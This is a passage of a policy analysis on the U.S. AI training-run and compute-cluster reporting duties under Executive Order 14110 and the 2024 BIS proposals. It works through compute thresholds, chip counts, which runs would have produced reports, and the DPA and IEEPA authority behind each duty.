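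That proposal covered only U.S. persons, so a Delaware company would have to report its cluster in Malaysia, but its Malaysian subsidiary would not. A company formed abroad could apparently own servers in Ohio without reporting them.

The proposed regulation is also less specific than the order about what BIS would learn. In the Federal Register text, the four topics that BIS's questions must cover are all about models, and none includes a cluster's location or computing power. BIS could add questions and presumably would have asked for both. The regulation also applies to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a provider that had owned one for years could argue that it had nothing to report, although BIS's explanation suggests otherwise.

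BIS put the cluster-reporting requirement into practice only through its January 2024 survey. It described the recipients as companies developing or planning to develop AI models, so it is uncertain whether a cloud provider with no models of its own ever had to report a cluster.

### Checking a run against a site

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula for the compute that a customer uses:

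operations = peak rate per chip × number of chips × utilization × active seconds.

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. A cluster report gives the product of the first two terms. If the developer supplies the dates, BIS can set utilization at 100 percent and calculate the most computation the site could have done.

Suppose that a provider has reported a cluster in Ohio with a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, and a developer states that it trained a model there in 30 days. The cluster could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. A claim of 5 × 10^26 exceeds this limit, so the developer must have trained for longer or used other machines, perhaps at an unreported site. A claim of 2 × 10^26 requires 64 percent utilization, which is high enough to justify a question. A claim of 1.1 × 10^26 would raise no doubts even if it were false.

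The cluster report does not identify the tenants, so it leaves most of a site's work unexplained. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second could complete about twelve runs of 10^26 operations in a year. If one developer reports one such run there, the cluster might have spent the other eleven months on smaller runs, on answering users' questions with existing models, or on a run that another developer concealed. Total capacity also does not show how many of the chips a particular run used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that without this information a developer can report some of its training and hide the rest.

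*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, though untested against parties that cheat. This is reasonable for clusters, since companies had reported some to Commerce by October 2024, but not for customers' training runs, which no provider ever had to report.

### The thresholds side by side

In the order, the Biden Administration set interim thresholds that were to apply until Commerce defined its own.

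| Text | Report | Training compute | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, interim | Developer | More than 10^26 operations for a model, or more than 10^23 for one trained mainly on biological sequences | No condition |
| Order, interim | Cluster | No condition | One data center, networking over 100 Gbit/s, capacity of 10^20 operations per second |
| Order, interim | Provider | More than 10^26 operations for a model | One data center, networking over 100 Gbit/s, capacity of 10^20 operations per second |
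| January 2024 proposal | Provider | No number | No number |
| September 2024 proposal | Developer | More than 10^26 operations in a run | No condition |
| September 2024 proposal | Cluster | No condition | Networking over 300 Gbit/s, capacity over 10^20 operations per second |

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce left the provider threshold to later interpretive rules, which an agency can normally issue without another round of public comment. It said only that the conditions might include the compute used to pre-train a model. Until Commerce issued such a rule, the order's interim test would presumably have applied, which required a run to meet both the compute condition and the cluster condition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise interprets the provider duty as covering a foreign customer's run only if it takes place on a cluster that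 meets the order's definition.

### How long a run takes

A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second needs 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at that peak. At 40 percent utilization, it needs about 29 days.

A cluster half that size needs about 58 days at 40 percent utilization. A foreign customer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations in two months, and the provider would not have to report it under the interim test because the cluster is too small. Even a cluster with a capacity of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a sixth of the threshold, could finish in six months.

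The Canadian company's 25,000 chips, at 10^15 operations per second each, have a combined capacity of 2.5 × 10^19, which is too low to meet the interim test on its own. But the chips might be part of a provider's cluster of 100,000 such chips, and the order does not specify whether to count only the rented part or the whole cluster. If the whole cluster counts, the same contract could be reportable at a large provider but not at a small one.

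The problem also affects checks on American developers. The run from August 1 to November 20 used 2 × 10^26 operations in 112 days, which at 40 percent utilization requires a capacity of about 5.2 × 10^19 operations per second. A cluster of that size is below the 10^20 reporting threshold, so the Ohio site's absence from BIS's cluster reports would not contradict the developer's account.

Heim and colleagues recognized that the cluster threshold was too high to capture every cluster capable of training frontier models, but expected it to help the government identify the relevant companies. The arithmetic supports both judgments. A list of the largest owners is useful even if it omits some suitable clusters, but BIS could not treat it as complete.

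*Cloud Wars* (Blue and Shankar, 2024) objects that malicious actors who know the precise threshold can stay below it. The objection is stronger against the cluster condition than against the compute condition. A developer can stay below 10^20 operations per second by renting half as many chips for twice as long, at about the same total price, and finish only a month later, whereas staying below 10^26 operations requires a smaller training run.

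### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Many companies trained models in 2024 on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The number of H100s needed to reach the capacity threshold depends on numerical precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. An H100 does about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the order counts each calculation as one operation in both cases.

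It also depends on sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zeros arranged in a regular pattern. NVIDIA's product page lists up to 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. A footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet explains that these figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The technical note *Peak FLOPS* points out that the chip does not actually do twice as much arithmetic with sparsity. The number of H100 chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second is therefore:

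| Precision | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 101,000 | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit | About 50,500 | About 25,300 |

BIS removed part of this uncertainty in September by specifying "without sparsity". Its rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as NVIDIA does. *Peak FLOPS* derives the 16-bit figure from 528 processing units that each perform 512 such pairs per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. At two operations per pair, this gives about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. An owner that counted each pair as one operation would need about 202,000 chips to reach the threshold.

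Neither the order nor the proposal specifies a precision. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the 8-bit figure, but an owner of 75,000 H100 chips could argue that the 16-bit figure applies and that it therefore has no reportable cluster. According to an NVIDIA post on the chip's design, the H100 switches between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations during training, so actual use does not settle which figure applies. The choice also affects the time estimates. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster that reaches 10^20 only at 8 bits would take 58 days instead of 29 if the developer trains at 16 bits.

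Whether Elon Musk's company xAI had to report its Colossus supercomputer could have depended on the numerical precision used to measure capacity. With 100,000 H100 chips, Colossus would have been about 1 percent below the threshold at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. *Colossus versus El Capitan* gives it a capacity of only 6 × 10^18 operations per second with the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing. That figure would not have exempted xAI from reporting, because both the order and the proposal refer to capacity for training AI.

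Reaching the threshold takes far fewer of the newer chips. On the day BIS published its proposal, the cloud company Oracle was advertising a cluster of up to 131,072 NVIDIA Blackwell chips with a peak of 2.4 × 10^21 operations per second, according to TechPowerUp (2024). At that rate, about 5,500 chips would reach 10^20 operations per second. However, advertised peaks can refer to low-precision arithmetic. heise online's *Zettascale10* notes that Oracle's figure for a later system, 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second from 800,000 chips, applies to 4-bit numbers. Whether a 4-bit rate counts as capacity "for AI training" would depend on how far developers can train at that precision. But even at 8 or 16 bits, faster chips would bring smaller and smaller installations over a fixed threshold. The order allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

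### Networks and buildings

Both cluster definitions require machines that are "transitively connected", so two machines belong to the same cluster if they are linked through others. Raising the network threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s probably made little difference to H100 clusters. TechPowerUp reports that the network in Eos, an NVIDIA supercomputer built from these chips, transfers data at up to 400 Gbit/s. The proposal does not specify whether to measure the speed per cable, per chip or per machine, which could matter for an owner that uses several slower cables instead of one fast one.

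Dropping the single-datacenter condition had a clearer effect. Suppose a provider owns two neighboring data centers, each with 60,000 H100 chips, and connects them at 400 Gbit/s. At 16 bits, each data center has a capacity of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and together they have about 1.2 × 10^20. Under the September proposal, the provider would have to report them as one large cluster. Under the interim provider test, however, each data center is too small, so the provider would not have to report a foreign customer who trained a model across both.

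BIS's proposal is less clear about what would happen if the two buildings were in different cities. BIS's explanation uses the term "networking", but the draft regulation uses "data center networking", which might not include long-distance lines. If it does include them, BIS would also have had to decide what to enter as the location of a cluster with several addresses.

### Biological models

The order's developer threshold was 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100 chips perform 10^23 operations in less than three days. At $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $140,000, compared with $140 million for 10^26 operations. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) also associates the higher threshold with runs costing about $100 million and says that probably very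 few American companies had spent that much on one.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) states that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model at 10^26 operations, but one model had an estimated training compute above the lower, biological threshold.

The interim provider test had no biological threshold because the provider report concerned malicious cyber activity. If a foreign laboratory had rented 1,000 chips for a month to train a protein model with 10^24 operations, its American provider would not have had to report it, even if the provider knew what the laboratory was doing. An American laboratory training the same model would have exceeded the order's developer threshold but would not have had to file the quarterly notices proposed in September, because BIS left biological models between 10^23 and 10^26 operations to a separate survey.

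### Counting by model or by run

The order applies the 10^26 threshold to all the compute used to train a model, while the September proposal applies it to a training run. Suppose an American developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 for later training that improves its reasoning. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold. If each stage is a separate run, neither requires a notice under the proposal. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including fine-tuning, a definition that could cover each stage separately or both together.

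Counting by run is practical for a start-up that downloads a published model and trains it further. The start-up may not know how much compute the original developer used, but it can count its own operations. However, developers could avoid the notice by dividing a long training process into stages.

The interim provider test also counts operations by model. If a foreign customer trained the same model in the same two stages on one provider's large cluster, the provider would have to add the operations from both stages, whereas an American developer might not have to. A provider that hosted only the second stage would have records of only 4 × 10^25 operations and might have no reason to suspect that the model's total exceeded the threshold.

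## Which training runs would have had two reports

Even a run far above every threshold would have produced two independent reports only if both the developer and the cloud provider had a duty to report it. In the simplest arrangement, where one company rents servers from a U.S. provider to train its own model, the two proposals could not both apply, because the company had to be a covered U.S. person to owe a report itself and a foreign person for the provider to owe one.

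### Two definitions, one dividing line

The term "foreign person" comes from the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which defines it as anyone who is not a US person under that order. BIS wrote its own definition of a covered U.S. person for its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register. The two lists of US persons differ only in their last group, which covers any individual or entity located in the United States in the 2021 order but only individuals located there in the BIS proposal.

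The table applies both definitions to the same developers.

| Who trains the model | Covered U.S. person (September 2024) | Foreign person (Executive Order 13984) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Toronto | Yes | No |
| Canadian citizen living in Seattle | Yes | No |
| Delaware company, including its Tokyo branch | Yes | No |
| Japanese company with offices only in Japan, whoever owns it | No | Yes |
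| Cayman Islands company with its headquarters in California | Apparently no | Apparently no |

No row has two yeses, and no other example could, because nobody can be both a covered U.S. person and a foreign person. Everyone who fits BIS's definition also fits the 2021 definition of a US person, since BIS only narrowed the last group, and a foreign person is by definition someone who does not fit the 2021 definition. A company can be neither, as the Cayman Islands example shows.

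A training run would therefore have had two reports only if a second person was involved, such as a parent company, client, partner, foreign owner or reseller.

### The overlap in the order itself

The order would have allowed much more overlap, because it applied the developer duty to "companies" of any nationality. Under that wording, the Canadian company with 25,000 rented chips might have had to file a developer report, and its American provider would have reported the same run if the cluster was large enough. The same would have applied to every foreign developer that trained a sufficiently large model on a large American cluster. BIS removed this overlap when it limited the developer report to covered U.S. persons.

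It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act would have let BIS keep it. The Act's power to collect information, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to require reports from "any person" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. These words do not exclude foreign companies, but the government also needs a court that can enforce its demand. If someone ignores a subpoena under the Act, the government can apply to a federal court in a district where that person is found, resides or transacts business. The government can also serve court papers for lawsuits and prosecutions under the Act in any district where the defendant meets one of those conditions.

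These provisions would reach a French developer with a sales office in New York. A French developer that only rents servers in Ohio over the internet might argue that it transacts no business there, though that would be hard to argue about a $120 million contract. If the developer trains in France and has no American office, customers or suppliers, BIS could send it questions but could do little if it refused to answer.

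The reports must also serve the Act's purposes, which concern the U.S. industrial base. BIS had an argument that reports on foreign models would do so. One of its reasons for collecting test results was that the defense industry must prepare for foreign adversaries who use dual-use foundation models to develop weapons, and those adversaries might well use foreign models. The Act's definition of a domestic source also includes companies that do substantially all of the relevant research and production in the United States or Canada, so the Canadian company might have been easier to cover than the French one.

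Another obstacle is that officials may use the power only if no adequate and authoritative data are available from a federal or other responsible agency. A foreign developer could object that Commerce already had its provider's report, but that report is hardly an adequate substitute, because the provider has no safety-test results of its own and would often get its estimate of the number of operations from the developer.

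On balance, the Act seems to allow developer reports from foreign companies that do business in the United States. The January 2024 survey does not settle the question, because BIS has not said whether any of the companies it surveyed were foreign.

### Eight common arrangements

The next table assumes that both proposals had taken effect unchanged, that the run and the cluster exceed all the thresholds, and that the provider knows about the run. It also assumes that American developers have only American owners and that each developer trains the model for itself. The last column counts the independent parties that would report the run. Cluster reports do not count because they do not mention training runs.

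| Arrangement | Developer report | Provider report | Cluster report | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer on a US cloud | Yes | No | From the provider | 1 |
| US developer on its own cluster | Yes | No | From the developer | 1 |
| US cloud company training its own model | Yes | No | From the same company | 1 |
| US developer on a foreign company's cloud abroad | Yes | No | No | 1 |
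| Foreign developer on a US cloud | No | Yes | From the provider | 1 |
| Foreign developer renting US capacity through a foreign reseller | No | Yes, passed on from the reseller | From the US provider | 1 |
| Foreign developer on servers owned by a US provider's foreign subsidiary | No | No | No | 0 |
| Foreign developer on a foreign company's cloud abroad | No | No | No | 0 |

The first row is the Ohio case, in which the provider has its own records but no duty to report an American customer's run.

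A developer with its own cluster has no cloud provider. Other companies, such as its chip supplier and electric utility, will have records relevant to the run, but neither proposal required anything of them.

A cloud company that trains its own model has records from the team that trained it and from the division that runs the servers. BIS could ask for both and look for contradictions. That might expose a careless mistake, but the two groups are not independent sources because the same management is responsible for both.

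An American developer is still a covered U.S. person when it rents servers abroad, so it has to notify BIS if it trains on a Norwegian company's cloud in Norway. The Norwegian company does not have to report the run or the cluster. BIS would therefore know less than in the Ohio case, and could not check whether the site was powerful enough for the run.

If a foreign developer used a US cloud, only the provider would report. Commerce would learn who the customer was and roughly what it planned, but the September proposal would give it no right to ask the developer about its safety tests.

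When a US provider sells through a foreign reseller, both companies handle the report, but the provider cannot see which of the reseller's customers used the chips, so the table counts only one source.

In the last two rows, the government receives no report, though it would receive one if the subsidiary rented its servers from its American parent. A foreign developer can therefore avoid a report by choosing a cloud company that the rule doesn't cover, perhaps at a higher price or with a longer wait for chips. An American developer has its own duty to report, whichever cloud it uses.

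### A second person behind the run

The Department of Commerce extended the provider report to transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. The developer report depends on who conducts the training run. If a US person conducts a run for a foreign person, both reporting duties can apply.

The proposals overlap most clearly in a case like the following. A Japanese company has its Delaware subsidiary train a language model. The subsidiary rents 25,000 chips from a US provider and its engineers in California run the training, while the parent pays for everything and receives the weights. The subsidiary would have to notify BIS because it is a covered U.S. person. The provider would also have to report its transaction for a foreign person if it knew about the parent's role. The two reports could be checked against each other because the provider and the subsidiary have separate records.

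The text does not quite settle whether the provider must report a run that a subsidiary does for its foreign parent. The exemption for customers with only American owners applies to an account "opened for use by" a US person. Only individuals count as owners in the definitions that AGORA reproduces, so the subsidiary's account seems to be exempt if the parent's shares are widely held and an American executive controls the subsidiary. The provider would then have no duty to report the run. But Commerce could also reasonably say that the subsidiary opened the account for its parent's use rather than its own, in which case the exemption would not apply.

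If the subsidiary trains the model for its own American business, the case for a provider report is much weaker. The parent will profit from the model through its shares, but if that were enough, everything a foreign-owned company does would be "for" a foreign person. Commerce did not define the phrase, and none of its four examples involves a subsidiary. Presumably it would matter who paid, who directed the work and who received the weights.

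Under the order alone, the subsidiary's contract would probably not require a provider report, because the order refers to a foreign person who itself "transacts" with the provider. The training runs with two reports under the order would therefore be those of foreign developers that rent directly from US providers, while under the proposals they would mainly be those of US persons that train models for foreign persons.

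In Commerce's examples, a US company that trains a model for a foreign client must report the transaction. Under the September proposal, it would also have to notify BIS of a run above 10^26 operations. Both reports would come from the same company, so a match between them would do almost nothing to confirm either one. There would be a second source only if the company rented the servers from another cloud company that knew about the foreign client.

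**Foreign subsidiaries of American developers.** If an American developer's Irish subsidiary rents servers from a US provider, the provider must report the run because its customer is foreign. Whether BIS also gets a developer report depends on who conducts the run. If the American parent's engineers operate the training and the subsidiary has only signed the contract, the parent must notify BIS, which then gets two reports. If the subsidiary's own staff do all the work, BIS probably gets only the provider's report. The September proposal does not define "conducting" a run, and it does not attribute a subsidiary's run to its parent.

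An American developer could avoid filing a developer report by moving the training run to its subsidiary in Dublin, but the cloud provider would then have to report the run. If the subsidiary also bought its own servers there, the developer could avoid both reports.

**Joint projects.** Under the provider rules, a joint venture can be a person, so its nationality depends mostly on where the partners form it. If the partners don't form a company, each keeps its own status. Suppose an American university and a French company jointly train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The university must notify BIS, at least if its staff help conduct the run. If the French company signs the contract with a US provider, the provider must also report, and both reports cover the whole run.

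But the partners might each rent half of the capacity from different providers. The French company's provider would see about 6 × 10^25 operations and might have no reason to suspect that the whole run exceeded the threshold. The university's provider would have an American customer, though the French partner's interest in the work might make that rental partly "for" a foreign person. If neither provider reported, the government would learn of the run only from the university.

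**Foreign resellers with American customers.** If the January proposal, read literally, required the cloud provider to report an American developer that rents through a reseller in Singapore, BIS would have had both the provider's report and the developer's own notice. BIS could then have checked that developer more easily than one renting directly in Ohio. Commerce very likely did not intend this, and a final rule would probably have removed it.

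The American start-up with a 30 percent owner in Toronto would be another case with two reports, if Commerce did intend providers to report such customers. Such cases would be rare, because a foreign founder who moves to the United States to run the company becomes a US person by living there.

### What a match would confirm

The Japanese company's Delaware subsidiary is a good test case because its provider has no stake in the model. If the subsidiary decided on the run in February, signed the contract on March 3 and trained from June 1 to September 8, the provider's report would be due on March 18 and the subsidiary's first notice on April 15. BIS would then send the subsidiary questions.

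BIS could confirm the developer's identity fairly well by comparing the customer's name in the provider's report with the one on the subsidiary's notice.

BIS could also learn for whom the subsidiary was training the model, which neither report would establish alone. BIS must ask developers about ownership of the weights. If the subsidiary answered that it owned them, but the provider's records showed payments from a Tokyo bank and account managers logging in from Tokyo, BIS would have good reason to ask more.

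Both parties file their first reports before training starts, so agreement between those reports shows only that they describe the same plan, not that the run took place. The subsidiary would report in later notices that training was under way, but Commerce would have to ask the provider, for instance after September 8, whether the customer had used the chips. If the provider confirmed this, BIS would have two independent accounts of a run that took place.

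If the subsidiary did not send a notice on April 15, BIS would know from the provider's March report which company to ask and what to ask about.

BIS could confirm much less about the training run's size from a match. The rental has the same number of chips and the same dates as the Canadian company's, so BIS would again need data on how heavily the customer used the chips, if the provider had kept any.

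### Companies that neither report would reach

The Cayman Islands company in California appears to be a US person under the January proposal but not a covered U.S. person under the September one. If it rented servers in Ohio for its own purposes and trained a model there with 10^27 operations, neither the company nor the provider would have to report the run. The only report would be the provider's report on the cluster.

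The size of this gap depends on what it means for a company to be "located" in the United States, which neither proposal defines. A headquarters there is presumably enough. If a small office is also enough, a French developer could stop being a foreign person by opening one in Palo Alto, and its American cloud provider would no longer have to report its runs. A narrower reading would treat only the Palo Alto office as a US person. The provider would then have to find out whether that office or the Paris headquarters was the customer for each rental of computing power.

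The definition gives some support to the wider reading. It treats an American company and its foreign branches as a single US person, so it would be natural to treat a French company and its American office as a single person too. But Commerce would have had good reason to reject that reading, because it would defeat much of the purpose of a rule about foreign customers.

The more natural reading is that the employer, not the engineer, conducts a training run. BIS describes its aim as collecting information from "U.S. companies", so it seems unlikely that it meant to put the duty on employees. If the engineer who operates the training did "conduct" it, some runs that would otherwise have no report would have one. The Cayman company's engineers are in the United States and are therefore covered U.S. persons, so the engineer operating the training would have to notify BIS. An American citizen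 who works for a laboratory in Paris would also have to report the laboratory's runs, even those on French servers.

Alternatively, the Cayman company may be training the model for a foreign person, such as a client in Singapore. The provider must then report the transaction once it knows about the client. This would not affect a company that trains models only for itself.

BIS could easily have closed this gap by deleting the word "individual" from its definition or returning to the order's word "companies". The Defense Production Act would not have prevented either change, since a company headquartered in California can clearly be found there. Without such a change, a developer could have deliberately used the gap by forming a company abroad and signing the cloud contract in that company's name, which would have cost very little compared with a large run.

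If a foreign cloud company with a data center in Ohio counts as located in the United States, it is a US person under the January proposal and therefore a US provider. It would have to report large training runs by its foreign customers. But it is not a covered U.S. person under the September proposal, so it would not have to report the cluster they trained on.

### The developers of 2023 to January 2025

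The best-known American developers of the period all belong in the first three rows of the table of arrangements. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's. The cloud companies would not have had to report these runs, because the rule did not cover American customers. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so if the rule had covered American customers, the reports would have come from companies with a large stake in the models.

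Meta trained its Llama models on its own clusters, and xAI did the same with Grok 3, so neither company had a cloud provider that could have confirmed its report.

Google trained its Gemini models on its own machines. However, its laboratory Google DeepMind has staff in both Britain and the United States, and a British company in the group would be a foreign person. If that company rented capacity from Google's cloud business for a training run, Google might have had to file a provider report on a member of its own group, and that report would not have been an independent source.

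Mistral, a French developer, agreed in February 2024 to use Microsoft's cloud for training, and Microsoft took a small stake in the company. This resembles Commerce's example of an American company that invests in a foreign developer and supplies its computing power. Only Microsoft would have reported any large run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on its own machines in China. That run is effectively in the last row, since neither proposal would have given the government a report on it.

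Hardly any of these companies' runs reached the reporting threshold. BIS made a similar judgment in September 2024, citing a survey of large models that the research group Epoch AI had published in April. The most precise public figure comes from Meta, which said it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two fifths of the threshold, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Outside estimates for Mistral Large 2, released the same month, are around 2 × 10^25.

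The most likely exception is Grok 3. Epoch AI later estimated its training compute at several times 10^26. In early January 2025, Elon Musk said that pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, was complete. xAI released the model in February, four weeks after President Trump rescinded the order, so most of the training took place while the order was in force.

The hardware makes the estimate plausible. The Colossus cluster began operating around the beginning of September 2024. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, its 100,000 H100 chips could have performed about 4 × 10^26 operations by early January. The calculation does not show how much of that capacity xAI devoted to Grok 3, but a quarter of it would have reached the threshold.

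OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released at the end of February 2025, may be another exception. OpenAI has not published an operation count for it, and outside estimates are less certain than those for Grok 3.

If both proposals had been in force, only xAI would have had to report the Grok 3 run to BIS. Likewise, only OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5, if that run was above the threshold, even though Microsoft had records of the servers. Neither proposal took effect, so BIS could have learned of these runs only through its survey or from companies that volunteered the information. BIS has not said whether xAI or OpenAI received the survey.

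No foreign developer is publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on an American cloud before January 20, 2025, and no American company is publicly known to have done so for a foreign parent or client. On the public evidence, then, no run would have had two reports to compare, even with both proposals in force. Some providers might still have reported large rentals to foreign customers because these "could result" in such a model, but Commerce would have had no developer report to check them against.

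## Why the two duties were drafted differently

Neither the order nor the two proposals explains why American developers had to report their own training runs while cloud providers had to report only those of foreign customers. Any explanation is an inference from the statutes behind the duties, the sequence of events and a news report about an earlier plan.

### The statutes behind section 4.2

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or Congress grants the power to do so. The Trump administration cited IEEPA in the first sentence of Executive Order 13984. The Biden administration began Executive Order 14110 by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, and named particular statutes only where it used them.

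Section 4.2(a), which covers the developer and cluster reports, invokes the Defense Production Act. Section 4.2(c), which covers the provider report, begins with the President's finding that the government must take further steps against foreign hackers who use American cloud services. Section 4.2(e) then lets Commerce use the President's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to carry out the provider report and the identity checks that subsection (d) would require of foreign resellers.

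IEEPA requires the President to tell Congress when he uses it. President Biden did so on October 30, 2023, the day he signed the order, in a letter to the Speaker of the House. The letter appears in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the House printed as House Document 118-75. The letter covers subsections (c), (d) and (e) but not (a). This omission confirms that the President did not claim IEEPA authority for the developer report. It is little evidence of how he viewed that report, because the letter had to report only actions under IEEPA.

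### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, after the outbreak of the Korean War, and has reauthorized it 53 times, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The original act let the government set wages and price ceilings, but the developer report needed only the act's much milder power to collect information from "any person".

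In 2003 Congress added a sentence to the U.S. Code confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS regularly conducts such studies for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. Its surveys typically cover employment, finances, supply chains and research.

In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS presented the developer and cluster reports as part of this work. Manufacturers already use AI models to make aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, clean up satellite and radar signals, and detect cyberattacks faster. Dual-use foundation models might do all of this better. BIS therefore wanted to know how many American companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, in case the government needed to stimulate development. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough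 for military products.

This reasoning makes American companies the natural subjects of the report, which probably explains why BIS limited the developer duty to covered U.S. persons. However, BIS gave no reason in the notice, and the act's wording is broader.

### The dispute over the developer report

It is uncertain whether the DPA could support even the developer report. Morrison Foerster raised the question soon after President Biden signed the order but did not answer it. The government may use the act only for the "national defense", which the act defines to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and directly related activities.

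The safety tests are the hardest part to fit into this definition. A developer that had never sold anything to the military would have to report whether its chatbot could help amateurs make biological weapons. It could object that this is a public safety question, and that Congress did not pass the act to give the government general oversight of dangerous products. BIS argued that test results would show whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter adversaries who might use such models. This does connect the tests to defense, but a similar argument would work for almost any dangerous technology.

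BIS might have found some support in a part of the definition that it did not quote. Morrison Foerster points out that "national defense" also includes protecting critical infrastructure and certain emergency preparedness activities, such as measures to reduce a hazard's effects on civilians. A biological weapon is clearly such a hazard, but the preparedness activities must take place under a particular title of the Stafford Act, a disaster-relief law, and collecting test results from AI developers is not an obvious example of such an activity.

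The other items are easier to defend. The number of large models under development, the strength of their protections and the location of large clusters are facts about an industry that the military may depend on. The act also lets the President decide which reports are "necessary or appropriate", so a court would probably have upheld most of the developer report. No court is known to have ruled on the question before President Trump rescinded the order.

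### What IEEPA allows

IEEPA gives the President powers over private transactions once he declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lists foreign exchange transactions, certain bank transfers, and imports and exports of currency or securities that he may regulate. He may also regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

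The statute, as published on the legal website OpenJurist, lets the President require "any person" to report under oath on such dealings before, during or after they take place. An American cloud provider must therefore report, but only on transactions with a foreign connection. In its January 2024 proposal, Commerce chose to require a report soon after the contract but none at the end of training, although the statute would have allowed both.

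The requirement of a foreign connection predates IEEPA. The House Committee on International Relations (1977), in its report on the bill that became IEEPA, described the same limit in the Trading With the Enemy Act, whose emergency powers the President had used until then. The bill confined those powers to wartime and created IEEPA for other emergencies.

The Canadian company that rents 25,000 chips from an American provider has an interest in the contract, so IEEPA can cover the rental. In the Ohio case, a company with only American owners rents American servers. No foreign interest is involved, so IEEPA would not ordinarily let Commerce demand a report on the rental.

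However, the statute does not explain exactly where Commerce drew the line. The words "any interest" would probably have allowed Commerce to require provider reports on a Delaware company that trains a model for itself but has a Japanese parent, and very likely on the Cayman Islands company with its headquarters in California. Commerce's definition of a foreign person excludes both companies because it comes from the 2021 order.

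IEEPA also lets the President use its powers only against the threat for which he declared the emergency, in this case malicious cyber activity. Training a language model is not in itself malicious cyber activity, so the order needed some link between a foreign company's training run and hacking. This probably explains why the provider report covers only large models with capabilities that could help hackers. The Department of Commerce proposed a long list of such capabilities, including finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up access, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. A good general-purpose model could help with several of these. But the order's interim test for the provider report measures only computing power, so a model trained with 10^26 operations could meet it and still be poor at hacking.

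### From the 2015 emergency to the 2023 order

President Obama declared the national emergency behind the provider report in Executive Order 13694 on April 1, 2015, to freeze the property of hackers. He amended that order in December 2016, and President Trump built on it with Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. Steptoe's *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers IaaS New Know Your Customer Requirements* explains that Trump's order required Commerce to write rules making cloud providers identify foreign customers and keep records on them. The order also allowed Commerce to impose "special measures", which restrict the access of foreign persons or whole foreign jurisdictions that use American cloud services for hacking.

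The order was a response to foreign hacking, not AI training. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021), issued that day, described cloud services as a loophole that foreign hackers had exploited to steal intellectual property and sensitive data. In a letter to Congress quoted on LexBlog, President Trump wrote that hackers often moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence before American officials could trace them through legal process.

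The Biden administration at first took no formal position on the 2021 order. In September 2021 Commerce asked the public how to carry it out and received 21 comments, but it did not propose a rule for more than two years. Executive Order 14110 then added the training-run report and the identity checks by foreign resellers, and in January 2024 Commerce proposed a single rule covering these additions and the 2021 requirements.

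The table shows how the main terms passed from one document to the next.

| Term | Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | Defines it | Uses the 2021 definition | Uses the 2021 definition |
| US person | Defines it | No definition of its own | Uses the 2021 definition |
| Infrastructure as a Service product | Defines it | Uses the 2021 definition | Uses the 2021 definition |
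| US cloud provider | Defines it | Uses the 2021 definition | Adds that American resellers count and foreign subsidiaries do not |
| Foreign reseller | Defines only a reseller account | Defines it | Uses the 2023 definition |
| Dual-use foundation model | No definition | Defines it | Uses the 2023 definition |

Most of the terms that determine who must report, and about whom, therefore date from 2021. The 2023 order mainly added terms for resellers and AI models.

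### Whether the law required the difference

The choice of IEEPA explains why providers had to report only on foreign customers, but not why the drafters didn't also use the DPA to require reports on American customers. Cloud companies with large enough clusters already had to report those clusters under the DPA, and the drafters could have also asked them which customers trained large models there.

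The next table compares what each statute would probably have allowed. It gives a reading of the two texts, which no court has confirmed.

| Requirement | DPA information power | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| American developer reports its own run | Probably allowed | Not allowed without a foreign interest |
| US provider reports a foreign customer's run | Probably allowed | Allowed if it helps to counter the cyber emergency |
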